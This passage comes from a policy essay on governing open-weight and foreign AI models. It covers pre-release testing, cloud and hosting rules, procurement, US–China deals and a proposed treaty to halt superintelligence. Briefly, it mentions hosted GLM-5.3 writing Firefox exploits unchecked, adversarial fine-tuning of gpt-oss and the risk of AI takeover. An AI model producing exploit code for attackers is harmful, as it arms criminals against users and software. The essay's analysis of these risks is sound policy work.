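Anyone can test OpenCo's model after it publishes the weights, but by then attackers have the model too. When the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3, which was then only an online service, they could warn defenders but had no power to delay the release of its weights. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. Outsiders can't freely do this when they test a model through an online service.

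A law could treat a developer's refusal to cooperate with testing as a failed test and bar companies from selling the model. This would give developers that earn money in the market a strong reason to cooperate, but would have little effect on those that only give their weights away. Such a rule is needed because only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic.

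Testing can't cover a model that its developer keeps secret. Anthropic says in its statement that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. It also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement.

### Acting where people use models

Governments that can't reach a foreign developer may still reach the companies that run, distribute or buy its models.

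Cloud providers are the most obvious place to start. A bill before Congress would extend export law to some foreign remote use of chips in American data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology expects it to require providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. But checks designed to catch large training runs would miss most misuse. GLM-5.3's weights fit in the memory of about ten H100s at one byte per parameter, so the 750 chips that the November rule allows could run up to 75 copies. Checking everyone who rents ten chips would affect a great many ordinary businesses.

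Companies that run open-weight models for customers could monitor for attacks. None of the hosting companies Epoch used stopped GLM-5.3 from writing exploits for Firefox. Monitoring would make such work riskier for criminals, but it would also expose honest customers' private data and sometimes block people investigating an attack. A narrower rule would require these companies to check customers' identities and close an account after a credible report of abuse, without reading everyone's requests.

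A site such as Hugging Face could require a test report before it listed a very capable model. This would encourage developers to test, because most users look for models there. But OpenCo could post the files on its own website or on a Chinese alternative such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Removing a model after release would be even less effective. GLM-5.3 had over 410,000 downloads in one month. If each download produced a lasting copy, deleting 99.9 per cent of them would still leave about 400, and the owner of any one could post it again.

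Banning businesses from using Chinese models would cost more and achieve less. Amodei objects that the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. It could also be expensive, because Chinese models account for more than half of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, according to China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). Nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that restricting access would cripple hundreds of AI businesses. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because large companies often buy directly from a developer, but small firms that chose these models for their price would suffer.

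Public procurement is an easier tool to use. A government can refuse to buy any model that hasn't had an independent safety test, and it may not need a new law to do so. Several governments have already restricted particular products. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025 over data security concerns. A purchasing rule would give FollowCo a reason to submit its model for testing, and might do the same for Z.ai if it wanted government customers abroad. It would not affect people who run a downloaded copy at home.

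### Agreements between governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate how long other developers would take to catch up under different pauses. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore gain most of the time that a medium-length slowdown requires.

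The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can check the other's compliance. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because an epidemic would threaten China as well. A deal might require developers in both countries to test whether a model could help someone make such weapons before publishing its weights. Each government could check models published in the other country by downloading them.

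China might accept wider duties in exchange for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes an International AI Agency to certify countries' regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in chip production involve only one to three firms worldwide, so few companies would have to cooperate. By comparison, goods subject to nuclear export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. But the offer conflicts with present American policy, which denies China the best chips to preserve America's lead, however well China regulates AI.

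Anthropic's proposals contain the same tension, because they would deny China chips but also need its cooperation on testing. Anthropic answers that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a warning that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. Neither claim has been tested. A modest lead may be safer to negotiate from than an overwhelming one, but it leaves less time for a slowdown if the talks fail.

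### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much more ambitious agreement. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can proceed safely. They think this could take decades.

One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

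The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP a little over four years from now, and developers could build it without breaking the limit. The coalition would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and could impose sanctions or take stronger measures against a country that defied the ban.

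Unlike a leader-only rule, the treaty would bind FollowCo and OpenCo as tightly as LeadCo. But it would not remove the open-weight models that already exist. The treaty allows sixteen H100s, which have enough memory to hold GLM-5.3, so an extortionist could keep using that model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Whether the treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, and someone who worries chiefly about ransomware would think it isn't.

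Existing declarations are much less demanding. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's November 2026 report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

| | Who has to join | Limits on developers | How others could check |
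|---|---|---|---|
| US–China deal on biological risks | Two governments | Tests before release | Download published models; secret ones stay hidden |
| Chips in exchange for regulation | Chip-making countries, then importers | Each country's certified rules | International agency |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | No training above 10^24 FLOP; research bans | Inspectors and chip tracking |
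| Paris Call | Whoever wishes to | Outside tests "where appropriate"; no common risk limits | No agreed method |

The Paris Call's promise to share alerts about serious incidents could still help defenders in the countries that signed. But it adds little to what governments know about followers, since the best-known signatories are companies that leader-only rules already cover.

### Do leading companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

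Critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

China Daily, a state-run newspaper, argues more bluntly that Amodei's statement uses the language of national security to protect "a closed-source monopoly business model". It calls distillation a standard technique that American laboratories use too, and complains that Americans call it "engineering" when they learn from Chinese models but "theft" when Chinese companies learn from theirs. As an example, it reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, built on DeepSeek's published architecture.

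The comparison leaves out whether the developer gave permission. DeepSeek published its design for others to use, whereas Anthropic says Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. China Daily also says Washington has shown no public evidence that Chinese companies illegally extracted model weights or data, but the accusation is about answers, which can be collected without stealing weights. The newspaper's broader point about evidence is stronger, because the public figures come from the accusers' own records. An independent review of those records would help settle the matter.

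Some of the proposals would benefit the companies that make them. When Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centres, more chips are left for everyone else. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have approached American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, though the new rule may not be the only cause. Cheaper chips are worth a lot to a company like Anthropic. Action against distillation also protects its product.

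Amodei replies that shielding American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". The best evidence is that he opposes the ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. He also supports rules that would cost Anthropic money, including the state laws, which exempt most of its smaller rivals, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would burden the leading companies most.

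A rule can be right even if some of its supporters profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. If AI developers would gain from a rule they support, legislators have a reason to look closely at its details, such as who would write the tests and which models would be exempt.

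The charge of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that leader-only rules miss everyone else. A rule on the leaders alone gives small rivals an advantage, and extending it to those rivals takes the advantage away. Suppose an independent test costs $2 million. That would be a negligible expense for a leader with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of FollowCo's revenue if FollowCo earned $10 million. A government could avoid much of this burden by paying for the tests itself and requiring them only for models that do well on a cheap screening test, though FollowCo would still face a delay before release.
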